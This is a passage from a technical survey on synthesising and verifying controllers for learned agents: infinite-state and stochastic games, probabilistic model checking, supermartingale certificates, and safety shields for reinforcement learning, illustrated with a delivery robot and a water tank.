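Thomas asked what happens between these extremes and suggested starting with pushdown automata. These have finitely many control states and a stack of unlimited height, and they can read and change only the top of the stack. A robot that piles up parcels and can reach only the top one is such a system. Its game graph is infinite because every possible pile is a different state. Results by Bruno Courcelle already made it possible to decide whether a winning strategy exists. Thomas expected that one could also construct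 such a strategy, but he left open whether this was possible and what the running time would be.

Walukiewicz's *Pushdown processes*, first published in 1996, answered both questions. If a player can win such a game, another pushdown automaton can carry out a winning strategy, though it may have to be exponentially larger than the one that defines the game. The robot could carry out such a strategy by storing a note with each parcel it loads and reading the note when that parcel is on top again. An algorithm can find the winner in exponential time. The closely related problem of checking pushdown systems against formulas of the μ-calculus is complete for exponential time, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. Seibert independently proved that the pushdown strategy exists and is computable.

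*Formats of Winning Strategies for Six Types of Pushdown Games* (2010) shows that for several types of games defined by simpler machines, a simpler machine is also enough to play a winning strategy. For example, if a deterministic one-counter automaton defines the game, the winner can play with an automaton of the same type.

Thomas also proposed a winning condition that makes sense only on infinite graphs: some stack content must recur infinitely often. For the robot, this means that the pile keeps returning below some fixed height, since there are only finitely many piles below that height and one of them must then recur. No condition on finitely many colours can express this directly, but Cachat, Duparc and Thomas showed how to compute the winning region and a memoryless winning strategy in *Solving Pushdown Games with a Sigma_3 Winning Condition*. *Games with Winning Conditions of High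 Borel Complexity* extends the decidability result to a family of increasingly complex conditions, but the running time for the family as a whole exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials.

### Infinitely many moves

In a pushdown game, each state allows only finitely many moves. If a move can be any natural number, as when a customer orders any quantity, the alphabet is infinite too. Brütsch and Thomas (2022), in *Solving Infinite Games in the Baire Space*, study games in which the players take turns choosing natural numbers and a parity automaton determines the winner. Because the alphabet is infinite, logical formulas specify the automaton's transitions.

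Drucker and Rabinovich treat such games and pushdown games in a common framework. They consider parity games definable over the natural numbers or an infinite tree in monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over sets as well as individual elements. For these games, an algorithm can determine the winner and produce a formula that defines a memoryless winning strategy. This generalises Walukiewicz's result but doesn't give his bound on the running time. The theorem extends to higher-order pushdown automata, which have stacks of stacks, but fails for the more powerful collapsible pushdown automata.

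Other work lets specifications refer directly to numbers. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) uses LTL modulo theories, in which a formula can contain a comparison such as "the battery level is above the distance to the depot" in place of a yes-or-no proposition. If the variables have infinite ranges, a state of the resulting game can have infinitely many successors.

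The attractor computation may then never finish. Suppose a robot is x metres from its charger, where x can be any natural number, and each move brings it one metre closer. Round i adds the distance i, so the computation never ends, even though the robot can reach the charger from any distance. A program can avoid this by proving that x falls with each move and can't fall forever, then adding all distances in a single step. The synthesis tool *Issy* (2025) uses this technique, called attractor acceleration, and *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2026) develops it further.

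No such tool can solve every game. A program with two unlimited counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero can simulate any Turing machine, so games with such counters are undecidable in general. A tool that gives only correct answers will therefore give no answer on some inputs, however long it runs.

### Unbounded and continuous state

The Büchi-Landweber theorem thus applies directly to a learned agent only if finitely many states are enough to describe the agent's surroundings. Unbounded quantities are sometimes manageable, as the pushdown results show, depending on how the system can use them. If the robot's pile can hold at most ten parcels, the game is finite again, though it may be very large.

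If the distance to the charger is a real number, it can fall with every move without ever reaching zero. The robot might start a metre away and cover half a metre, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The argument that worked for natural numbers therefore needs a minimum step. If each move covers at least ten centimetres until the robot arrives, it arrives after at most ten moves.

A designer can also divide the continuous space into finitely many cells and solve a game on those. When the next cell is uncertain, the environment chooses it. If the finite map includes every transition that can really occur, and the robot can always tell which cell it is in, then a strategy that wins on the map also wins in reality. However, some goals that the robot can achieve in reality can't be guaranteed on the map. Suppose each cell is a metre long and the robot moves half a metre at a time. After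 a move from the first cell, it may be in the first or the second, so the environment on the map can keep it in the first cell forever. No strategy on the map can then guarantee that the robot reaches the charger, although the real robot leaves the cell after at most two moves.

For safety such a map may still be good enough, since its extra runs only make the solution more cautious. For liveness the designer has to add an assumption, for example that a robot eventually leaves its cell if it keeps driving forward. The solver does not check this assumption, so the designer has to justify it from the robot's minimum speed.

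## When the environment is random: checking a policy and finding the best one

Modelling a corridor or a staircase as an adversary is often too pessimistic. If a designer knows how often the corridor is crowded and how often a step comes loose, a program can compute the exact probability that a given policy meets an omega-regular specification, and the highest probability that any policy could achieve. In both cases it first finds which behaviours can go on forever, then solves equations for the probability of ending up in one that meets the specification.

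### Checking a fixed policy

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. To find the probability of moving from one state to another, the program multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each action by the MDP's probability that the action leads to the next state, then adds the results over all actions. If the policy has finite memory, each state of the chain is a pair of a map state and a memory state. The program then builds the product of the chain and a deterministic parity automaton, as it would for a game graph, so that every state of the product has a colour.

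Next, the program looks for bottom components. A bottom component is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and in which every state can reach every other. With probability 1, a finite chain enters a bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often. This is because, as with the fair coin in the corridor, the chance of reaching a given state within some fixed number of steps never falls below a positive minimum. The highest recurring colour is therefore the highest colour in the component, and the run satisfies the specification if that colour is even.

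It remains to find the probability xₛ of ending up in such an accepting component from each state s. These probabilities satisfy the linear equations

xₛ = Σₜ P(s, t) · xₜ,

where P(s, t) is the chain's probability of moving from s to t, and x is 1 in every accepting component. The program also has to set x to 0 at every state that can't reach an accepting component. Otherwise, a robot that always waits at D gives the equation x_D = x_D, which any number solves.

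Now let C be a fair coin, and let the stairs drop the robot into the pit with probability 0.1. Suppose a learned policy waits at D with probability 0.6, takes the short way with probability 0.2, and takes the long way and the stairs with probability 0.1 each. Each visit to D ends in the pit with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01, so the robot survives 100 visits with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37. A visit leads to a delivery with probability 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.29, so the robot makes 29 deliveries on average before it falls. But every state can reach P, and P has no exit, so {P} is the only bottom component and the policy meets the specification with probability 0.

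| Policy | Bottom components reachable from D (highest colour) | Probability of meeting the specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the learned policy | {P} (1) | 0 |
| always wait | {D} (1) | 0 |
| stairs once, then always the long way | {D, L, G} (2) and {P} (1) | 0.9 |
| the learned policy, with the stairs' share given to the long way | {D, C, L, G} (2) | 1 |

The policy in the third row needs one bit of memory, to record whether the robot has taken the stairs. Its equations are trivial, but those of other policies may not be. Suppose the robot chooses between the short way and the stairs with equal probability until its first delivery, then always takes the long way. Before that delivery, x_D = ½x_C + ½x_S, x_C = ½ + ½x_D and x_S = 0.9. The solution is x_D = 14/15, or about 0.933.

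Policies that behave very differently can have the same probability of meeting an endless requirement. The learned policy and the policy that always waits both score 0, although the learned policy delivers 29 times on average and the waiting policy never delivers and never falls. If the robot has a limited working life, its designer should also compute the probability of a failure within that life, as Gross did for the blood platelet policy.

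### Which automata work with chance

As in a game, a deterministic automaton works with any acceptance condition. A nondeterministic one may not, because its choices have to be made without knowing the future.

Nondeterministic automata are easier to use when the environment is random than when it is an adversary. The two-state automaton for "eventually always *a*" did not work in a game, because the environment could make *a* false as soon as the automaton moved from "undecided" to "settled". In a finite Markov chain, the automaton can stay in "undecided" until the run enters a bottom component. If *a* holds throughout the component, moving to "settled" is safe. If *a* fails somewhere in the component, then with probability 1 it fails infinitely often and the formula is false.

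This automaton is limit-deterministic: it makes all its choices in a first part and is deterministic once it enters the second, which contains the accepting states. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that every omega-regular specification has such an automaton. Any way of making the automaton's choices gives a lower bound on the true probability of satisfying the specification, since an accepting run proves that the word satisfies it. The bound may be poor. If the automaton always stays in "undecided", the bound is 0 even when a eventually holds forever.

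Limit-determinism alone doesn't guarantee that the best choices reach the true probability. Suppose an automaton first guesses whether the second letter will contain a, rejects if the guess was wrong, and otherwise accepts everything. It accepts every word, because one of the two guesses is always right. But if a fair coin determines the second letter, each guess fails half the time, and the product gives probability 1/2 for a requirement that every run satisfies. The translations from LTL that researchers use for MDPs avoid such guesses.

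### Finding the best policy

When the policy isn't fixed, end components replace bottom components. An end component is a set of states together with some of the actions available in them. These actions never lead outside the set, and the robot can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. Whatever policy the robot follows, with probability 1 the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component, because an action that the robot takes infinitely often produces each of its possible results infinitely often. Conversely, a robot in an end component can stay there forever and visit all its states infinitely often with probability 1 by choosing at random among the component's actions.

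The robot's largest end component consists of D, C, L and G with every action except the stairs. Waiting at D forms a smaller one inside it, and P forms another on its own. S belongs to no end component, since a robot on the stairs may fall and never return. The largest component has highest colour 2, so the robot can win almost surely from all four of its states. From S, its highest possible probability of winning is 0.9.

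A large end component whose highest colour is odd can still contain a smaller one that is good. If someone repaired the stairs and the robot had to keep delivering but eventually stop using the stairs, the largest end component would include S, which would have colour 3. The program would then remove S and look for end components in what remains.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* by Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) summarises the general method. The program first finds all states from which some policy wins with probability 1. This set depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities, and graph algorithms can compute it in less than quadratic time. From any other state, the highest probability of winning equals the highest probability of reaching this set. If the MDP is finite, the problem therefore reduces to reaching a target once.

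To find the highest probability of reaching the target, a program can keep a lower and an upper bound for each state, starting from 0 and 1, and repeatedly update both from the next states until they are close. End components can prevent the bounds from meeting. Suppose the robot only has to deliver once, and the only choices left at D are waiting and the stairs. The lower bound at D soon reaches the true value, 0.9, but the upper bound stays at 1 because waiting leads back to D, whose upper bound is 1. The usual remedy is to merge each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. D then has only the stairs left, and P has no actions left, so P's value is 0. The upper bound at D falls to 0.9.

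### An opponent and chance together

In many settings, a designer knows how often some uncertain events happen but not others. They may have good statistics for loose steps but no idea how people will behave in the corridor. A stochastic parity game covers this case by adding chance to a game between two players. In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026), a quantitatively winning strategy must reach its threshold λ against every strategy of the opponent.

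For almost-sure winning, a program can remove chance from the game by replacing each random state with a small gadget of choices. With only the colours 1 and 2, the gadget can give the environment two options. It can let the system pick the next state, or it can pick the state itself, in which case the play passes through an extra state of colour 2. If the environment picks infinitely often, colour 2 appears infinitely often and the system wins. To win, the environment must therefore let the system pick every time from some point on.

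At the corridor, the environment can send the robot back to D, but it loses if it does so infinitely often. At the stairs, the environment needs to pick P only once, because colour 2 cannot occur after that. The robot therefore wins the new game if it always takes the short way and loses if it keeps taking the stairs, just as in the random version. With more colours, the gadget needs a concession for each level, which enlarges the game by a factor of roughly the number of colours. Any solver for ordinary parity games can then solve the enlarged game.

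Thresholds below 1 are harder. In an MDP, the robot's best probability of winning was its best probability of reaching a state from which it wins almost surely, but this may not hold with an opponent. Suppose that after each delivery the environment either sends the robot back to D or tosses a coin, which takes the robot either to the pit or to a place where it can deliver undisturbed forever. The robot keeps delivering if the environment never tosses the coin, and wins with probability 1/2 if it does. So the robot wins with probability at least 1/2, even though the environment can keep it from ever reaching the undisturbed place.

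A different split works here. Choose a region I of the game and look for one strategy that has two properties:

- it stays in I forever with probability at least λ;
- with probability 1, it either satisfies the parity condition or leaves I.

The strategy then satisfies the parity condition with probability at least λ, because runs that leave I have probability at most 1 − λ and runs that stay in I but violate the condition have probability 0. In the coin example, I contains everything except the pit, and λ is 1/2.

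The first property has a proof that is easy to check because it only involves each state and its direct successors. Baier and colleagues assign each state a number x between 0 and 1, an upper bound on the probability of leaving I. The number is 1 outside I, and inside I it must be at least its expected value after the next move, whatever action the opponent chooses. If x is at most 1 − λ at the start, the strategy stays in I with probability at least λ. For the robot that takes the stairs once, x is 0.1 at S and at D before the trip, 1 at P, and 0 everywhere else.

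The split is also exact for a memoryless strategy on a finite game. Let I be the set of states from which the strategy wins with positive probability against every opponent. Baier and colleagues prove that the probability of staying in I equals the probability of satisfying the parity condition. They use this result to build *actionable strategy certificates*, which describe many winning strategies at once.

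Tools for stochastic parity games are scarce. According to Baier and colleagues, PRISM-games handles safety and reachability but not parity, and Storm can read such games but not solve them. Mungojerrie solves them by reinforcement learning, but its guarantee holds only in the limit. Deciding whether the system can reach a given threshold is in both NP and coNP, as is solving ordinary parity games.

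### Policies too large for an explicit chain

An exact check is still possible for a neural network if a program can run the network at every reachable state, as in the blood platelet example. The explicit chain becomes impractical when the input is a camera image, positions are real numbers, or the network carries its own memory from step to step.

One response is to learn a finite model from data and check the policy on that model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn checkable models as they act, and points to work that measures the gap between a learned model and the environment. The paper is a research agenda rather than a tested system. Delgrange notes that current estimates of the gap are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. In one of the paper's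 examples, a delivery agent discovers a rarely used shortcut. Forklifts drive there, but none appear in the data, so the agent's model predicts that the shortcut is safe.

Even when a learned model's measured error per step is small, its predictions about endless runs may be badly wrong. Suppose the model is accurate except that it leaves out a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step. Over a thousand steps, its predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001. Over an endless run, it may predict success with probability 1 when the true probability is 0. A bound on the error per step therefore supports claims about a limited number of steps, but claims about endless runs also require showing that the model includes every transition that can really occur.

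Recurrent networks add a further difficulty because they summarise the history in a hidden state, a list of numbers updated at each step, so the same observation can lead to different actions. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that extracting a finite automaton from such a network requires a discretisation that grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. With 64 numbers and two levels for each, there are already about 1.8 · 10¹⁹ combinations. Methods that enclose the hidden states in a box avoid enumerating these combinations, but the box also contains hidden states that no real history can produce, so these methods may report violations that could never happen.

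Marzari and Marchesini instead estimate the frequency of violations by sampling. For a fixed observation, their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates how much of the space of possible hidden states would make the policy take an undesired action. It runs the trained policy to collect hidden states that occur in practice and trains a classifier to identify similar ones. It then samples hidden states, keeps those classified as similar, and counts the violations. The estimate is meant to be within a chosen error ε with confidence 1 − δ. They prove that computing the exact answer is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

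Sampling takes less computation. By a standard bound, about 26,500 independent samples are enough to estimate a proportion to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, however large the network is. But the result is much weaker than a check of an omega-regular specification. It concerns a single decision at a single observation, and an estimate of zero violations still allows a wrong action in up to 1% of cases. The estimate also measures a volume of hidden states, and a small volume may contain the states that occur most often.

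For teams of agents, Marzari and Marchesini report the figure for the worst agent, which can understate the team's risk. If ten agents each independently take an undesired action with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one does is nearly 0.1.

### Supermartingale certificates

A third approach extends the idea of a rank to random systems, including those with infinitely many states. In a reachability game, the rank falls with every move, but in a random system it only needs to fall on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. A function that maps the system's state to such a quantity can certify that the system meets a specification.

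These certificates often use Streett pairs. A pair (A, B) requires that if the run visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. A list of such pairs on a suitable deterministic automaton can express any omega-regular specification. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, state the conditions for one pair. The certificate W assigns a non-negative number to each state in a set that contains the starting state and that the run never leaves. The expected next value of W must satisfy:

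| Current state | Expected next value of W |
| --- | --- |
| in A but not in B | lower than the current value by at least a fixed ε > 0 |
| in neither A nor B | no higher than the current value |
| in B | no restriction |

Since W can't fall below zero, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is at most W/ε. So the probability of visiting A infinitely often without returning to B is zero.

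For the robot that always takes the short way, let A contain all states and let B be {G}. Setting W to 4 at D, 3 at C and 0 at G satisfies the conditions with ε = 1. D leads to C, where W is lower by 1. The coin at C leads to G or D, where W averages 2, which is also lower by 1. Each value is the expected number of moves until the next delivery. A reader can check the values without knowing how they were found, which matters more when the state is a vector of real numbers and the certificate is a formula.

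*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first certificate of this kind for all omega-regular properties, but it covered only satisfaction with probability 1. Two preprints in spring 2025 extended the method to lower probabilities. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) converts any certificate for satisfaction with probability 1 into a quantitative one, provided that no finite beginning of a run affects whether the run satisfies the specification, as is the case for parity and Streett conditions.

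Henzinger and colleagues combine a safety function and a liveness function on the product with a limit-deterministic automaton. The safety function starts at or below a negative number η, falls by at least ε on average at each step, and must be at least 0 at states from which the automaton can no longer accept. If the safety function's change per step always lies in an interval of length M, the probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most exp(8ηε/M²). The liveness function proves that, with probability 1, the run either keeps visiting accepting states or leaves the region where the safety function is negative. Stochastic parity games use the same split.

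The test system is a random walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, so the walk drifts to the left, but it gets stuck forever if it passes 100. The walk must return to zero or below infinitely often. The safety function −9 + (5/16)x works with η = −8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, so the probability of failure is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045.

Henzinger and colleagues' program found certificates for eleven tasks on two versions of this walk, each for probability 0.9999, in 0.35 to 172 seconds on a laptop. For five of the tasks, it also constructed the controller. The method requires polynomial dynamics and a polynomial controller, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural policy. All eleven tasks are one-dimensional, so it's unclear how well the method scales. A search that finds nothing is inconclusive, because some systems meet their specification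 but have no certificate of this form.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) gives an example that helps explain such gaps. A gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets a dollar on a coin. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfavourable while in debt, and wealth and debt are unlimited. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and never recovers. If the chance of winning in debt is 0.45, a gambler who owes one dollar has a 2/11 chance of never becoming solvent again, and a gambler who does recover eventually falls back into debt. But the expected time until the first debt is infinite. A Streett supermartingale would give a finite bound on the expected number of solvent steps, so none exists here.

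Abate and Ichtchenko divide the problem into safety and reaching suitable regions with probability 1, for which complete proof rules already existed. On chains with countably many states, a certificate exists whenever the property holds with probability 1. For lower probabilities, their certificates can prove a bound arbitrarily close to the true value.

The corridor that gradually becomes blocked, where the robot gets through with probability 1/2, shows why such a method may not reach the exact value. A robot that has to deliver only once still has some chance of success at every attempt, so no region separates the hopeless states from the others. If the region I contains only the first 99 attempts and the delivery, the split proves a bound of 0.495. Including more attempts brings the bound closer to 1/2, but no finite number of attempts is enough to reach it. Despite completeness, no algorithm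 can find a certificate in every case where one exists, because a chain with infinitely many states can simulate any program.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming*, seek upper as well as lower bounds. They also ask conditional questions, such as how likely one temporal property is to hold given that another does. They split a Rabin condition into sets that the run may visit only finitely often and sets that it must visit infinitely often. To make the bounds computable, they introduce stricter versions with a fixed number k, for example that the run never goes more than k steps without a visit. This can change the condition substantially. The robot on the short way delivers infinitely often with probability 1, but for any fixed k, it will also, with probability 1, eventually go more than k steps without a delivery.

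Abate and colleagues look for certificates in the value function V, which suits learned policies better because many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate it. V is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ for a discount factor γ below 1. If the reward is 1 at each visit to B and 0 elsewhere, V rises on average as the policy approaches B, so W = 1/(1 − γ) − V falls. For the robot on the short way with γ = 0.9, W is about 8.24 at D, 8.05 at C and 7.42 at G. From C, the expected next value of W is 7.83, so the condition holds there too.

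This simple reward works if B must recur unconditionally and the expected time until the next visit to B is bounded. For general Streett pairs, Abate and colleagues propose two rewards. The first also gives a reward at states from which the policy will never visit A or B again, so the designer has to know which states those are. The second requires only the specification, but it penalises visits to A outside B, and the reward for B must be large enough to outweigh those penalties. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 10 times the penalty is enough if the expected number of such visits before reaching B is at most 7. If that number can be as high as 1,000, the reward must be over two million times the penalty, though a discount factor closer to 1 reduces the required ratio.

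They tested both rewards on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight specifications. For each specification they used two policies, one that meets it almost surely and one that doesn't. The certificates were valid for every policy of the first kind and invalid for every policy of the second. The model checker PRISM independently computed the probability of meeting the specification as 1 for the first kind and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the second.

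The experiment confirms the theory on a problem that PRISM could already solve. The value functions were exact because the transition probabilities were known and the system of equations was small. Neural value functions and continuous spaces are left for future work, and Abate and colleagues knew of no data-driven method for constructing omega-regular supermartingale certificates. An approximate value function could still serve as a candidate certificate, since any candidate that passes the check is valid. But the check has to cover every state in the invariant set, and computing the expected next value at each one requires knowing the dynamics.

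### What samples alone cannot establish

Suppose the transition probabilities are unknown and a learner can only try actions in a simulator. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee: after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance, they output a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Palasamudram and colleagues report that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for LTL specifications in general, or even for reaching a target once.

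A small example shows why. Let D have two staircases to G and no other exits. One is safe, and the other drops the robot into the pit with a tiny probability p. The robot must deliver forever, so it succeeds with probability 1 if it always takes the safe staircase and with probability 0 if it keeps using the other. Suppose an algorithm is said to need only N trips in the simulator. If p is 1/(100N), then with probability at least 0.99 no fall occurs during those trips, and the two staircases look the same. Any policy the algorithm then outputs succeeds with probability at most 1/2 for at least one of the two placements of the dangerous staircase. This holds for every N, because p can always be smaller.

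Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they give almost no weight to the distant future, so a fall that is unlikely to happen soon hardly changes the expected reward. But discounting also changes the task. Suppose the robot has to deliver once, the long way takes 20 moves, and the stairs take two and succeed with probability 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the long way is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and the stairs 0.9 · 0.99² ≈ 0.88, so the best policy for the reward takes a 10% risk of falling to save time, even though the specification doesn't reward speed. A discount factor of 0.999 corrects this, but not if the long way takes 200 moves. Delgrange suggests building the discount into the specification language, since there are discounted logics with PAC guarantees, but the designer then has to accept that later events matter less.

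Knowing a lower bound on the transition probabilities can restore the guarantee. If the learner knows that every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, then 500 trips without a fall are strong evidence that a staircase is safe, since the probability of seeing no falls on a dangerous one would be below 0.7%. Palasamudram and colleagues replace this knowledge with a series of guesses. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough samples that, if the assumption is true, it finds a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

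Eventually the guess is low enough, and the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best memoryless policies and the next best. From then on, every stage that succeeds produces an exactly optimal policy. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the policies are eventually all optimal. The learner can't detect when this begins, so stopping after any particular stage gives no guarantee about the resulting policy. However, Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies appeared quickly on standard benchmarks.

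For almost-sure winning, the learner may need much less information than a probability, because only the graph of possible transitions matters. In the example with two staircases, it is enough to tell the learner which staircase can drop the robot, without saying how often.

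## Building a safety shield from a winning region

To build a safety shield, a designer has to know what can happen after each action, but not how likely it is. A program uses this knowledge and a safety requirement to compute the winning region of a safety game. The shield blocks every action that could take the run out of that region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, preprint 2017, conference paper 2018) brought this method to reinforcement learning. Its shield uses only a policy's inputs and outputs, so it works with any policy, including one that is still learning.

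### From two automata to a table of allowed actions

The program starts from two deterministic automata, which both read the run one observation-action pair at a time. The specification automaton moves to an error state as soon as the run violates the requirement. The other, called the abstraction, describes the environment. It moves to an error state and stays there if it reads something the environment shouldn't be able to do.

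The abstraction of the environment must permit everything that can occur, but it may also permit behaviour that never occurs, as the map of cells for a continuous space does. A designer who knows the environment only roughly can therefore write one.

```
build_shield(specification, abstraction):
    game states = pairs (q, m) of a specification state q
                  and an abstraction state m
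    in each round, the environment picks an observation o,
        the system picks an action a,
        and both automata read (o, a)
    lost = pairs where q is an error state and m is not
    W = game states from which the system can avoid "lost" forever
    for each game state g in W and each observation o:
        allowed(g, o) = all actions that lead from g into W
    return allowed
```

The game is solved entirely before the run. During the run, the shield only tracks the current pair and looks up the allowed actions in the table.

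Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out per second at any time. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent controls the valve and must learn to save energy, because the designer doesn't know how the heater's consumption depends on the level.

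The resulting game has 602 states, and the system wins from most of them. The shield's table comes down to this:

| Valve | Time since last switch | Allowed settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| open or closed | under three seconds | the current one |
| closed | three seconds or more | open, up to 93 litres; closed, from 2 litres |
| open | three seconds or more | closed, from 4 litres; open, up to 97 litres |

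Alshiekh and colleagues give the limits of 93 and 4 litres, and the other two follow from the same arithmetic. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, and the level is at most 96 a second later. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and the level can reach 100 if nothing flows out. A filter that checked only the next second would allow the valve to open and detect the problem too late to correct it.

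### When the environment leaves the model

The 602 states include a single "paradise state" for all situations in which the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. Reaching this state counts as a win for the system. Otherwise, the environment could win with an impossible move, such as filling the tank instantly, and no shield would exist.

However, every action in the paradise state leads back to it, so the table allows everything there. If a faulty valve lets in ten litres in one second, a shield built exactly this way stops protecting the tank. Reaching the paradise state proves that the abstraction was wrong, so a designer can use it to trigger an alarm or start a cautious backup controller.

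### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

If the environment behaves as the abstraction describes and the game starts in the winning region W, then every run satisfies the requirement, whatever the policy does, and the shield always allows at least one action.

This holds because, for any state in W and any observation, some action must lead back into W. Otherwise the environment could produce an observation after which every action leads out of W, and the system could not win from that state. So the list of allowed actions is never empty, and since every action on it leads into W by construction, the run stays in W forever. W contains no lost states, so the specification automaton can't reach its error state unless the abstraction has reached its own, which never happens in an environment that fits the abstraction.

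The shield also blocks an action only if allowing it would forfeit this guarantee. Every action it blocks leads out of W, and from there the environment can force a violation without breaking the abstraction. In a game with n states, this takes at most n rounds.

An environment could choose at random among all the observations that the abstraction permits, each with probability at least p. Such an environment fits the abstraction and could have produced everything observed so far. After *a*, with probability at least pⁿ, it makes the moves that force a violation, whatever the policy does. So no shield can allow *a* and guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction.

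The abstraction may allow worse behaviour than the real environment ever produces. If the inflow of a particular tank never exceeds 1 litre per second, the agent could safely open the valve at up to 96 litres, but the shield still blocks this above 93 litres. A more precise abstraction would make the shield more permissive, but it would usually also make the game larger.

### Before or after the agent's choice

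A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

With a preemptive shield, the agent learns in an MDP without the unsafe actions. Each state of this MDP combines a state of the environment with a state of the shield. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges here too, provided the agent can observe the shield's state. In the tank, for example, the allowed settings depend on when the valve last switched, so the agent can't infer them from the water level alone. On the robot's map, the agent's location is enough to determine which actions are allowed.

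A post-posed shield also works for a finished policy that can't take a list of actions as input. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from an action that the shield replaced. Suppose the robot chooses the stairs and the shield sends it the long way. The algorithm could credit the stairs with the reward for the long way. The agent then learns that the stairs are just as good, and may take them if someone removes the shield. The algorithm could instead record a penalty for the stairs, which discourages the agent from choosing them without the robot having to fall. But the final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid every unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that in both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

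The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions in one step, up to four if it ranks three.

The 2017 experiments used five small tasks, and every shield whose computing time the paper reports took at most two seconds to build:

| Task | Safety requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9-by-9 grid | no crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | shielded agents never had negative rewards and tended to learn faster |
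| 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path |
| car on a 480-by-480-pixel track | no crashes | the unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training; the shielded one never did |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | similar scores, and no violations with the shield |
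| water tank | as above | all agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

The proof implies that shielded agents commit no violations if the abstraction is correct. The shields also usually sped up learning, which is the more interesting result, but tasks this small are weak evidence about larger ones.

Later experiments tested what happens when someone removes the shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield blocks moves that carry too high a risk of a collision in the near future. An "informed" shield also gives the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

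| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 870 | 913 |
| strict | 698 | 906 |
| strict, informed | 776 | 919 |
| lenient, informed | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with a shield, and the remaining differences could be due to chance. Without a shield, the agent that had learned from its own collisions did best. Penalties for blocked moves helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that such a penalty comes several moves before the collision would happen, which may make the danger harder to learn.

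### Earlier shields for hardware

Shields began as a way to protect digital circuits that are too complex to verify. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) attach a small circuit that monitors the main one and corrects its output. Some earlier methods of enforcing requirements at runtime halted the program on a violation or delayed actions until they were known to be safe. A circuit must produce an output at every step, so the shield has to correct an error immediately.

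One example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other.

A learned policy chooses its next action from the state that the corrected action led to, but a circuit has its own internal state, which the correction doesn't change. Suppose the farm road has green and the circuit outputs green for both roads. The shield can turn the highway red or turn both roads red, but it can't determine which a correct circuit would have produced, so it tracks both possibilities. If the next output is green for the highway alone, only "both red" is consistent with it. The shield registers a second error only if an output fits none of the remaining possibilities.

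A shield is *k-stabilising* if it changes the output for at most k steps in a row after an error. If the circuit makes another error during this recovery, the shield switches permanently to a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the requirements but no longer limits its changes.

The traffic light shield achieves k = 1. Bloem and colleagues tested it on a controller with a bug that sometimes moved green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step and then passed on the controller's output again. It could also have kept the farm road green for that step, but then the next output would have needed a correction too.

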